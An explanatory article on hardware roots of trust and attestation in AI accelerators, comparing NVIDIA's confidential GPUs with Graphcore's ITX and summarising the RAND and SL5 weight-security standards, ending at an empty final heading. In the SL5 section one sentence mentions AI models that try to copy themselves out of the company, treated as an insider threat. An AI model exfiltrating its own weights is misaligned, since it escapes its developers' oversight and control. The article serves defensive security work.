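# Hardware roots of trust in AI accelerators and how accelerators authenticate each other

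## Accelerators, host computers and the cryptography involved

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Graphcore's IPUs. It plugs into a server, called the host, and needs the host's CPU to supply it with programs and data. In a large training run, it also exchanges results with hundreds or thousands of other accelerators.

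A hardware root of trust is the small piece of circuitry and unchangeable code that an accelerator's security depends on. With a secret key that the manufacturer has certified, it lets the accelerator prove which chip it is and which firmware (built-in low-level software) it runs, and set up encrypted connections. This matters because the owner of a model often keeps the model and its data on rented servers that somebody else administers. The administrators, or an intruder with their access, could copy or alter both.

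### One training step across several accelerators

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a complete copy of the weights and works on different examples. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists what an accelerator must then store for every weight. The copy used for arithmetic takes 2 bytes. The gradient, a correction computed from the latest examples, takes 4 bytes, and a more precise master copy of the weight takes another 4. The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, keeps two running averages that take 8 more. At 18 bytes per weight, a model with five billion weights needs 90 GB, not counting intermediate results, which is more than the 80 GB of an NVIDIA H100.

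Larger models are therefore spread over many chips. If D accelerators divide the master copies and running averages among themselves, each stores 6 + 12/D bytes per weight, or 7.5 bytes with eight accelerators. Other schemes also split the model itself among the accelerators.

With the master copies divided in this way, a step runs roughly as follows:

1. The host reads examples from storage into its own memory and sends them to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and plug-in devices. The CPU also prepares and submits nearly all the work that the accelerators carry out.
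2. Each accelerator runs its examples through the model and computes gradients, which at first stay in its own memory.
3. The accelerators add up their gradients. In the common ring method each one sends about 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradients. For a billion weights and eight accelerators, that is 7 GB per accelerator.
4. Each accelerator updates its share of the weights and sends the new values to the others.

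The weights thus cross the links between accelerators at every step, not only when somebody loads or saves the model. In many arrangements, accelerators also exchange activations, the intermediate results that a model computes from its input. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in its account of how text becomes network traffic.

The route data takes between accelerators depends on how far apart they are. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses NCCL, the library that most software for NVIDIA GPUs uses for these exchanges. Inside a server, NCCL uses NVLink if it is available. NVLink is NVIDIA's scale-up link (a very fast connection between accelerators in one server or rack). Without NVLink, the accelerators can often access each other's memory directly over PCIe. Where that is impossible or slow, the process controlling one accelerator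 writes the data into shared host memory, and the process controlling the other reads it there.

Data sent between servers goes from accelerator memory over PCIe to a network card, through the scale-out network (Ethernet or InfiniBand), and over PCIe again into the remote accelerator. Some network cards can read accelerator memory directly. With others, the data first passes through host memory. Hu and colleagues found that one of the library's protocols for small messages always keeps its buffer in host memory.

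NVLink is much faster than the network but connects fewer GPUs. It links the eight GPUs on an NVIDIA HGX B300 board, or all 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. To reach GPUs beyond the board or rack, each GPU uses a network card that carries 100 GB per second in each direction, roughly a tenth of the NVLink rate, according to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026).

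### Who controls each part

| Part | What it holds or carries | Who ordinarily controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights, gradients, optimizer values, examples | The driver; host administrators can also reach it over PCIe |
| Host memory | Examples, programs, sometimes gradients | The operating system and hypervisor |
| PCIe | All traffic between accelerator, CPU and network card | The host's operator, or anyone who can physically tap it |
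| Scale-up link and its switches | Gradients, weights and activations inside a server or rack | The operator's management software |
| Network card and scale-out network | The same data between servers | The host's software and the network's operator |
| Management controller | Boot settings, firmware updates, remote console | Administrators, over a separate management network |

The driver is the software that operates a device, and it has complete control over most accelerators. It decides which parts of the accelerator's memory each program may use and places commands in the accelerator's queues. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for protecting GPUs, identified this arrangement as a large opening for attackers.

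In a cloud, the customer's programs usually run in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machines, assigns accelerators to them. The host's administrators can still access an accelerator even if the customer's virtual machine runs its driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100's security, notes that without special protection they can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory.

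The management controller, or baseboard management controller (BMC), is a small separate computer on the server's main board. It works even when the server is shut down, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used firmware package. Once inside the controller, the company's researchers used its remote console to change the host's boot parameters and obtain a command line on the host without the host's password. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that GPU clouds connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so an attacker who compromises one controller may be able to reach others.

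### The cryptographic tools

Accelerators use the same cryptography as web browsers and banks. The examples below use tiny numbers, but real keys are too long for anyone to find by guessing.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, called a hash, that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two files have the same hash, that is good evidence that they are identical.

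A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, the public key could be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key could be the number 7.

The owner of the private key can sign a message by doing a calculation on its hash. If the hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone with the public key can raise 16 to the power 3, divide by 33 and get the remainder 4 again. If somebody has altered the message so that its hash is 5, this remainder no longer matches the hash. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message.

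A digital signature does not show who holds the private key that made it. Certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a certain party, provide this information. They form chains in which each key signs the certificate for the next. The H100's chain starts with an NVIDIA root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the authority that provisions the chips, the individual chip, and the key that signs the chip's reports. The verifier must use its own copy of the root certificate, because a hostile host could invent the entire chain if the verifier accepted whatever root the host's software supplied.

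An old signature also remains valid, so an attacker could record a signed report and replay it later. To prevent this, the party checking the report first sends the accelerator a nonce, a random number used only once, which the accelerator must include in the report it signs. If the nonce is 83514, a report recorded yesterday will contain a different number and be rejected.

Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can read. Both start from two public numbers, here 23 and 5. The host-side program picks the secret number 3, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 10. The accelerator picks 7 and by the same rule sends 17. The program then divides 17³ by 23, the accelerator divides 10⁷ by 23, and both get the remainder 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 but cannot work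 out the shared secret when the numbers are of realistic size. An attacker who can alter messages, however, can run a separate exchange with each side and relay everything between them, so at least one side must sign its part of the exchange with a key that the other can check. Both sides then use the shared secret to derive session keys, which are temporary keys that each protect one connection.

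Encrypting data with a session key hides it but does not stop an attacker from changing it. In a widely used method of encryption, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. Flipping the first bit of a gradient of +0.5 changes it to −0.5, so an attacker can reverse the sign without being able to read the number. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the message if it does not match. With a counter that advances with every message, the receiver can also detect copies of old messages.

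### Roots of trust, attestation and trusted execution

A root of trust is the component that comes first in a chain of checks. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the short definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". According to the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, as quoted in the Estonian security dictionary AKIT, the component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Designers therefore keep it small.

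A measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration. The root of trust, or code that it has already checked, records the hash when the device starts, so that someone can later compare it with the value for the approved version. Attestation is a signed report of the device's identity and measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it against reference values, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer stores an encrypted AI model on its customers' devices, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that has passed attestation.

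Attestation improves security only if the verifier acts on the reports. Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several of the standards, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that merely logging them has no effect. The article adds that a software hash means little until someone ties it to an audit or to published code. For example, attestation can show that a chip runs version 5 of its firmware, but not whether version 5 is any good.

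A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, defines it as an environment that provides assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. When CPU makers introduced TEEs, stored files and network traffic were already routinely encrypted. Data in use remained exposed because a processor must have it in readable form, as the Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) explains. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how a CPU's TEE works on unencrypted data inside the chip and encrypts it again on the way out to memory.

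A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine inside such a TEE. The hypervisor can start it, stop it and assign devices to it, but can read only ciphertext from its private memory, because each CVM has its own memory encryption key. These protections do not guarantee availability, because whoever runs the host can always switch it off.

### From the CPU to the accelerator

A CPU's TEE protects only the CPU and the CVM's private memory. Devices may not read that memory, so the CVM must copy outgoing data to a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the device can read it. This works well for disks and network cards because they only store or transmit data. The CVM can encrypt a file before sending it, and the disk never needs the key. An accelerator, however, has to compute on the data it receives, so that data must eventually be unencrypted in its memory.

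If the accelerator has no protection of its own, the CVM has to put unencrypted data in the buffer. The hypervisor can read it there, an attacker with a probe can read it on PCIe, and host administrators can read it in accelerator memory. In an example from Volos and colleagues, a program multiplies two matrices on a GPU, and an attacker with privileged access can recover the matrices and the result even though the program runs in a CPU TEE.

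The accelerator needs the key to the encrypted buffer, but the CVM must first verify that it is dealing with a real accelerator and not with host software that imitates one. The accelerator must also block the host from accessing its memory. The accelerator itself therefore needs a device identity and support for attestation and key agreement.

Research on such designs started with Graviton, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). Graviton prevented the driver from managing GPU memory directly. The driver had to send requests to the GPU's command processor, which tracked the owner of each piece of memory and refused access to everyone else. The Microsoft-led team could not alter NVIDIA's hardware, so they emulated the new features on existing GPUs and measured overheads of 17 to 33% on machine learning benchmarks, mostly from encrypting and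 decrypting traffic. HIX, a 2019 design, changed the connection between CPU and devices instead, but did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

Graviton left the accelerator's own memory unencrypted, on the grounds that it sits in the same package as the processor and is extremely hard to tap. The H100 relies on the same assumption.

NVIDIA took a first step with new firmware for its Ampere GPUs. The firmware isolated memory used for computation, much as NVIDIA's GPUs already isolated the memory that holds decrypted frames of copy-protected films. Only one security processor could move data out, and only after encrypting it. This kept data confidential, but not code, and it could not prevent tampering with either. Microsoft offered the firmware to selected Azure customers as a preview.

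Full protection came with the next generation, Hopper. In July 2023 NVIDIA released confidential computing for the H100 as an early-access feature, which Gu and colleagues describe as the first commercial solution of its kind for GPUs. It still relies on the CPU's TEE, so the H100 must work with a CVM on a suitable AMD or Intel processor. The driver inside that CVM negotiates the session keys with the GPU.

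## The attacks the design is meant to prevent

Designers of confidential accelerators assume that an attacker already controls the host. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who can replace the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and can reach the GPU through the management controller. The attacker can also write new firmware to the GPU, move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot. The attacker could be a dishonest administrator, an intruder with an administrator's password, or a malicious program with the same privileges.

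Some attackers also have access to the wiring. With suitable equipment, they can record or change the signals on PCIe or on a cable between two accelerators. Others work in the supply chain and can tamper with a device, or swap it for another, before the customer receives it.

### Attacks and defences

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights from host memory or a bus | Control of host software, or a probe on the bus | Encryption up to the chip, and accelerator memory that the host cannot read |
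| Altering gradients in transit | Control of a buffer, link or network card | Authentication tags |
| Installing malicious firmware | Administrator access, or a place in the supply chain | A signature check whenever the chip starts |
| Substituting a fake device | Control of host software or of deliveries | A certified device identity key and attestation |
| Adding a rogue accelerator to a job | Control over which devices join | Mutual authentication and proof of membership |
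| Replaying old messages | The ability to record and resend traffic | Message counters and nonces |
| Forcing old firmware | Administrator access and an old signed release | A minimum version that the chip or the verifier enforces |

The easiest attack is to read the weights. Without protection, an administrator can copy the complete model from the staging buffer or from accelerator memory. Someone with physical access can capture it with a bus analyser, an instrument that engineers routinely connect between a host and a device to debug new chips.

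Encryption makes the recorded traffic useless. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's own description of the technology, explains that the encryption also mixes in a number that changes with every message, so an eavesdropper on the bus can't tell when the same message is sent twice. The GPU also blocks other routes to the data by disabling its debugging port and restricting the management controller to basic information about the card's health. It switches off the performance counters, which measure activity on the chip, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing.

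An attacker who controls a buffer or a network card can alter gradients while the accelerators add them up. Suppose eight accelerators each compute a gradient of +0.5 for the same weight. If the attacker reverses the sign of one, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Training continues without an error message, and the attacker has influenced the finished model. Accelerators can detect the change by checking an authentication tag.

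Malicious firmware can do lasting damage because it remains on the card after a restart or a change of customer. A malicious administrator can write a modified version to the card's flash memory, where it will run after the next reset. The administrator can then turn off the memory protection and copy the weights of every later customer. An accelerator with a root of trust therefore checks the firmware for a valid manufacturer's signature each time it starts, and refuses to run the firmware without one.

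Host software can also imitate an accelerator. The customer's driver sends its usual commands, a program on the host answers them, and the driver sends it the weights. A dishonest supplier could do the same with a counterfeit card. Neither the program nor the card has a private key that the manufacturer has certified, so neither can produce a valid signature on the verifier's nonce. A fake could forward the nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere, so the verifier must also tie the signed report to the encrypted connection. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that 34 of the 44 accelerators used in them lacked support for attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete mechanisms.

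An attacker can also use a genuine accelerator. Someone who controls the software that assembles a training job could add a ninth chip to a group of eight, and the other chips would then send it weights as part of normal training. The added chip would have a valid certificate from its manufacturer, so the others must also check that it belongs to the job. They cannot trust the host's list of members, because the attacker could add the extra chip to it.

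A replay attack works even if the attacker can neither read nor change the message. For example, an attacker could record the encrypted gradients of step 100 and deliver them again at step 101. The tag would still be correct because the content has not changed. On NVIDIA's GPUs, both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, and the receiver relies on its own count, so it cannot decrypt an old message. An attacker could also restart a job from an outdated checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. The Graphcore design described below puts a checkpoint counter in the attestation report so that the participants can detect this.

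Old firmware poses a similar problem. Even after version 6 repairs a flaw in version 5, the manufacturer's signature on version 5 is still valid, so an attacker can reinstall version 5 and exploit the flaw. To defend against this, the chip can store a minimum version number and refuse anything older, or the verifier can reject reports that show an outdated version.

### How the assumptions of NVIDIA and Graphcore differ

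ITX (IPU Trusted Extensions), NVIDIA's main rival in this comparison, is a set of experimental security features that Microsoft and Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 chip. It never became a product, but Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe testing it on a development board in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*. Unlike Graviton, which Vaswani and Volos also worked on, ITX exists in real hardware.

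| | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Graphcore ITX |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host | Hostile, except inside the CVM | Hostile; a version without any CPU TEE exists |
| Tapping or altering PCIe traffic | Covered | Covered |
| Factory | On neither of NVIDIA's lists of covered and excluded attacks | Hostile once the design is final |
| Links between accelerators | NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Trusted and unencrypted in the prototype |
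| Opening the chip package | Excluded | Excluded |
| Side channels | Performance counters disabled; power and timing measurements on neither list | Timing, power and physical probes generally excluded |
| Denial of service | Excluded | No protection; the host can end a job at any time |

The most important difference is the role of the CPU. In NVIDIA's system, the CVM holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. They point to the many flaws researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's CPU TEEs.

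ITX does not need a CPU TEE because a Graphcore program fixes every step, including data transfers, in advance. The developer compiles the program on a trusted computer, encrypts it and uploads it. The host then supplies encrypted blocks when the chip requests them, but it cannot control what the chip does next. On a GPU, by contrast, software on the host issues commands throughout the run. ITX requires everyone involved to trust the compiler. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other review the source code, compile it separately and check that they all get the same result.

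ITX aims to protect the integrity of training, which means that the finished model must be bit-for-bit identical to the one that training would have produced without an attacker.

ITX is designed to guard against a hostile factory from tapeout onwards. Tapeout is when the designers send the finished chip design to the manufacturer. The attacker may control assembly, the installation of firmware and secrets, and the collection of the data from which Graphcore issues certificates. For example, a factory worker who copied each chip's secret key could later impersonate the chips. In ITX, each device generates its own secret when it first starts, so there is no list of keys to copy.

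Vaswani and colleagues still trust the chip's designers, the authority that issues certificates and the contents of the finished chip packages. ITX therefore protects against a factory that installs false firmware, but not against one that secretly adds circuits to the chip. In the prototype, the root of trust is a separate chip on the board, and someone with a probe could attack its connection to the accelerator. The final design was meant to remove this weakness.

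Both designs exclude attacks that involve opening the chip package. Gu and colleagues think this would probably destroy a modern GPU, but a state could afford to ruin many GPUs. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs and found that physical threats were underestimated in 30 of them.

A side channel is information that leaks through a physical effect of a computation, such as its power consumption or duration. ITX does not try to prevent most side channels, but its design removes some of them. It gives the entire accelerator to one job at a time, so no other customer's program can run alongside that job and observe it. Access to the on-chip memory always takes the same time, so its timing reveals nothing about the data. Vaswani and colleagues also aim to resist glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip to make it skip or corrupt an instruction.

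An operator can cut the power, but doing so should not expose any data. NVIDIA's GPUs lose their session keys at every reset, and ITX erases the accelerator's memory before the host regains access.

### Who asks for this protection

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) listed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for accelerators. The company wanted GPUs that can prove their authenticity and integrity. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and developers could encrypt them for a specific GPU or group of GPUs. Users could likewise encrypt their requests so that only the intended GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI explained that weights can't simply be kept offline, as a certificate authority's most valuable key can, because a model is useful only on servers that people can reach. It also cautioned that the technology was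 at an early stage, that CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and that success was "far from given".

In a joint paper on confidential inference (the protected use of a finished model), Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise distinguish the customer's interest in keeping data secret from the developer's interest in keeping weights secret.

The research organisation RAND (2024) placed such protection within a broader plan to prevent the theft of weights. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked. After interviews with 32 experts, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

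- **SL1:** amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

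RAND included confidential computing among its measures for SL4, with the qualification "when available". For the highest security level, it called for hardware that can decrypt weights and compute with them but never release them in readable form. According to SecurityWeek, RAND estimated that such measures could take five years to put in place.

### The 2026 SL5 standard

The most detailed requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies could reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed for an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also classifies AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company as a kind of insider threat,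 although the current draft has no measures specific to such models.

The standard treats the accelerator as a security domain independent of the host. It adds to NIST's existing catalogue of controls, which is why the table below uses codes. These controls apply to accelerators in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the company's network where systems work directly with the weights. They are requirements for hardware that companies should order rather than descriptions of products.

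| Control | Requirement for accelerators |
|---|---|
| IA-3, identification and authentication | A hardware root of trust anchors authentication. In distributed work, "accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging data, without host-mediated trust". They also support remote attestation of their identity and configuration. |
| SC-28(3), cryptographic keys | A dedicated secure element stores the keys for attestation and encrypted data, and the host cannot access it. Identity keys provisioned in hardware let the accelerator prove which device it is. |
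| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | The accelerator, not the host, controls which memory the host can reach. "The host cannot override these policies even with privileged access." |
| SC-8(1), interconnects | Accelerators "cryptographically protect all data transmitted over chip-to-chip interconnects", against both disclosure and changes. They revoke the host's access to memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting before they restore it. |
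| SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), boot and firmware | The accelerator verifies its boot process in hardware and accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | The accelerator checks signatures on all code before running it, including the individual operations that make up a workload. |
| SR-9, tamper protection | Protection covers every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores. |

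IA-3 rules out host-mediated trust, in which accelerators trust each other only because software on the host introduced them or gave them keys. SC-8(1) requires encrypted links between accelerators and also requires data to arrive encrypted from its original source, so that the host cannot read it on the way in.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products fall short. On Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on a CPU TEE, whereas SC-49 puts the accelerator in control. They also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That is true of the more sophisticated attacks on the chip itself that SR-9 is meant to address, but NVIDIA's threat model does cover probes on PCIe.

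Companies cannot add these features to finished chips, so under the standard they should approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed and write the features into purchase contracts. They should then test a sample of the delivered accelerators, for instance by checking that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests may miss a backdoor in the circuits, which could bypass every other protection, so the standard also requires safeguards against tampering during design and manufacture. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

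### What a perfect accelerator could not stop

An accelerator will run any program that the software's owners approve, even one that writes the weights to a file. RAND's list of attacks therefore includes bribery, extortion and the placement of an agent among job applicants. Thiergart and colleagues guard against a single corrupt employee by requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights, but this does not help if both are corrupt.

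Programs that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one approved operation might copy data within the accelerator's memory, and another might send finished results to the host. A hostile host could use the first to copy weights into the area for results and the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They propose that firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or that developers merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data.

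Other attackers need only the model's answers. In distillation, they send it many questions and train their own model on the replies. In model extraction, they try to reconstruct the weights from the replies. Encrypting the connection prevents neither attack, because the attacker receives the replies as a customer. Most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain. The SL5 standard suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave, which gives an attacker less to train on.

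The standard also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 2-terabyte set of weights would take more than seven months to copy, even if every other defence had failed. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people legitimately need, and it does little against distillation, which uses those outputs.

Authenticated encryption does not stop a dishonest provider from supplying poisoned training data, because it can detect only changes made after the data is encrypted. In ITX, each data provider is responsible for the integrity of its own data.

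Finally, some of a company's most valuable knowledge is in the methods and design know-how behind its AI systems, rather than in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the theft of this knowledge. A competitor can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, without access to an accelerator.

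## How a chip gets its secret key and certificate

To prove its identity, an accelerator needs a secret key that no other chip has and a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms the matching public key. It normally gets both during manufacturing, so a dishonest factory could undermine the chip's security before any customer uses it.

### Where the secret comes from

The manufacturer usually burns the secret into fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that can be set only once. Only the root of trust can read them. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's device identity key is stored in such fuses and that only a security processor called SEC2 can access it.

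Microsoft and Graphcore chose another method for ITX. Its root of trust, a separate chip called the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), receives firmware in the factory but no secret. When the CCU first starts, an unchangeable program called the primary bootloader takes a random number from a hardware generator on the chip. It stores this number as the secret in flash memory and permanently blocks all other firmware from reading it. The secret never leaves the CCU, so even the manufacturer does not know it.

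If factory equipment handles the fuse values in readable form, a dishonest worker can copy them and, even years later, use any computer to sign attestation reports that appear to come from those chips. In principle, a chip could generate a secret itself and burn it into its fuses, so the risk depends on whether the secret ever exists outside the chip.

ITX prevents this theft, but a dishonest factory could still install a false bootloader that picks a predictable number, such as a hash of the serial number, or replace the CCU with one that already contains malicious firmware. The compromised board would then request a certificate like any other board. The manufacturer must be able to recognise that request as fraudulent without knowing the secret of any genuine chip.

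Vaswani and colleagues describe a procedure the manufacturer would have used to set up each chip's secret key and certificate if ITX had gone into production. An earlier version of their work, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), names Graphcore as the company that would issue the certificates.

1. Graphcore encrypts the CCU's firmware and stores the decryption key in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.
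2. In the factory, the module checks the certificate of each blank CCU, which is an ordinary microcontroller from STMicroelectronics. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only this microcontroller can read.
3. The firmware contains a secret that all CCUs in one production batch share. Each CCU can derive a signing key from it, and Graphcore has certified the public half.
4. After assembly, a tester restarts the board and collects its certificate requests. The tester also sends a nonce, which the CCU returns in a statement signed with the batch key.
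5. Graphcore checks the statement and issues the board's certificates.

The first two steps keep the firmware secret, but they do not stop someone from swapping in a CCU with different firmware. The batch secret is meant to expose the swap, because a replacement without it cannot sign the statement. However, anyone who extracts the secret from one CCU could pass off fakes as members of the same batch. The certificate for the batch key is valid only until the batch's production date, which limits how long they could do this.

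### How DICE derives a key for each layer of firmware

If all the firmware on a chip could read the device secret, a single bug could expose it permanently. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an architecture from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by giving each layer of firmware its own secret.

Let S₀ be the unique device secret, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the layers of firmware in the order in which they start. H is a hash function. F is a one-way function, which means that nobody can work backwards from its result to the secret that went into it. The chip then calculates:

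- S₁ = F(S₀, H(C₁))
- S₂ = F(S₁, H(C₂))
- in general, Sₙ = F(Sₙ₋₁, H(Cₙ))

Before a new layer starts, the current layer hashes the new code, derives the next secret, erases its own secret from working memory and hands over only the new one. The chip can turn any of these secrets into a key pair. The same secret always produces the same pair, so the chip can recalculate its keys at every start instead of storing them. Each layer uses its key to sign a certificate for the next layer's key, and the certificate includes the hash of the next layer's code.

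Because F is one-way, malicious code in the second layer gets S₂ but cannot calculate S₁ or S₀. If an attacker changes the first layer instead, its hash changes, and so does every secret from S₁ onwards. The altered firmware therefore cannot sign with the original firmware's keys.

DICE is already used in shipped hardware, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card has a chain of six certificates. The first three come with the card's software, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during production. The card creates the last two each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

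### The keys in ITX

The CCU has three layers of firmware. The primary bootloader is permanent. The secondary bootloader, which Graphcore can update, creates the keys and certificates. The confidential compute engine (CCE) then manages the TEE and signs attestation reports.

In a plain DICE chain, an update to the first replaceable layer changes all the keys derived after it. ITX adds a branch that does not depend on the firmware, so each card also has a permanent identity. Its hierarchy consists of six values:

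- The **unique device secret (UDS)** is the random number from the first start.
- The **hardware device identifier (HDI)** is derived from the UDS alone.
- The **composite device identifier (CDI)** is derived from the UDS and the hash of the secondary bootloader.
- The **card identity key (CIK)** is derived from the HDI. It is ITX's device identity key.
- The **platform identity key (PIK)** is derived from the CDI.
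- The **attestation key (AK)** is derived from the CDI and the hash of the CCE.

The primary bootloader calculates the two identifiers, erases its working copy of the UDS and passes the identifiers on. The secondary bootloader calculates the three keys and hands only the attestation key to the CCE.

A toy version shows which values an update changes. Let F(s, m) be the remainder when (s + m)² is divided by 97, where s is a secret and m is a hash. Suppose the UDS is 41, the secondary bootloader's hash is 12 and the CCE's hash is 20. The CDI is then (41 + 12)² = 2809, which leaves a remainder of 93. The other values follow in the same way, with m = 0 for the HDI and m = 1 for the CIK and PIK. (Anyone could reverse this F by trying all 97 possibilities, which is not feasible with real keys.)

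| Value | Toy formula | Original firmware | New CCE (hash 31) | New secondary bootloader (hash 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Random | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| HDI | F(UDS, 0) | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CDI | F(UDS, bootloader hash) | 93 | 93 | **66** |
| CIK | F(HDI, 1) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| PIK | F(CDI, 1) | 9 | 9 | **27** |
| AK | F(CDI, CCE hash) | 62 | **50** | **24** |

A new CCE changes only the attestation key. The platform identity key, which the manufacturer has already certified, signs a certificate for the new attestation key, so nobody outside the card has to do anything.

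A new secondary bootloader changes the card's platform identity key from 9 to 27, but the manufacturer's certificate is still for 9. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of the UDS could calculate the new key and certify it. Graphcore would have no copy, so it would have to collect new certificate requests from cards in customers' data centres and make sure each came from a real card.

### Recertification without a return to the factory

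ITX avoids this by letting the card identity key act as a small certificate authority on the card itself:

1. Before the update, an authority issues an update certificate with the hash of the new secondary bootloader, here 17. It also revokes the certificates of versions that should no longer run.
2. After the update, the card restarts and derives its new platform identity key, 27, and attestation key, 24.
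3. The unchanged card identity key, 22, signs a certificate for the new platform identity key. This certificate also contains the bootloader's hash.
4. The new platform identity key signs a certificate for the new attestation key.
5. The verifier uses the manufacturer's original certificate to check the card identity key, and then follows the card's own signatures down to the attestation key. It also checks that the bootloader's hash appears in a valid update certificate.

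Vaswani and colleagues say in one passage that the manufacturer issues the update certificates, and in another that a firmware authority of the cloud provider does. The difference matters to customers who do not trust the cloud provider, because the issuer decides which firmware versions verifiers accept. Either way, the primary bootloader would run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

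The secondary bootloader handles the private card identity key, so a malicious bootloader could certify a false hash for itself. In the toy example, a bootloader with hash 17 could create a key pair and use card identity key 22 to sign a certificate that gives its hash as 12. The verifier would then accept the card as running the old, trusted version. The manufacturer's signature check on firmware is the main defence against this.

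Vaswani and colleagues also designed a stronger version in which the primary bootloader creates both identity keys, signs the statement about the hash, and erases the private card identity key before any replaceable code runs. They left it out of the prototype to keep the primary bootloader simple. Keeping it short makes sense because nobody can correct a mistake in it after the chip leaves the factory.

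### NVIDIA's five certificates

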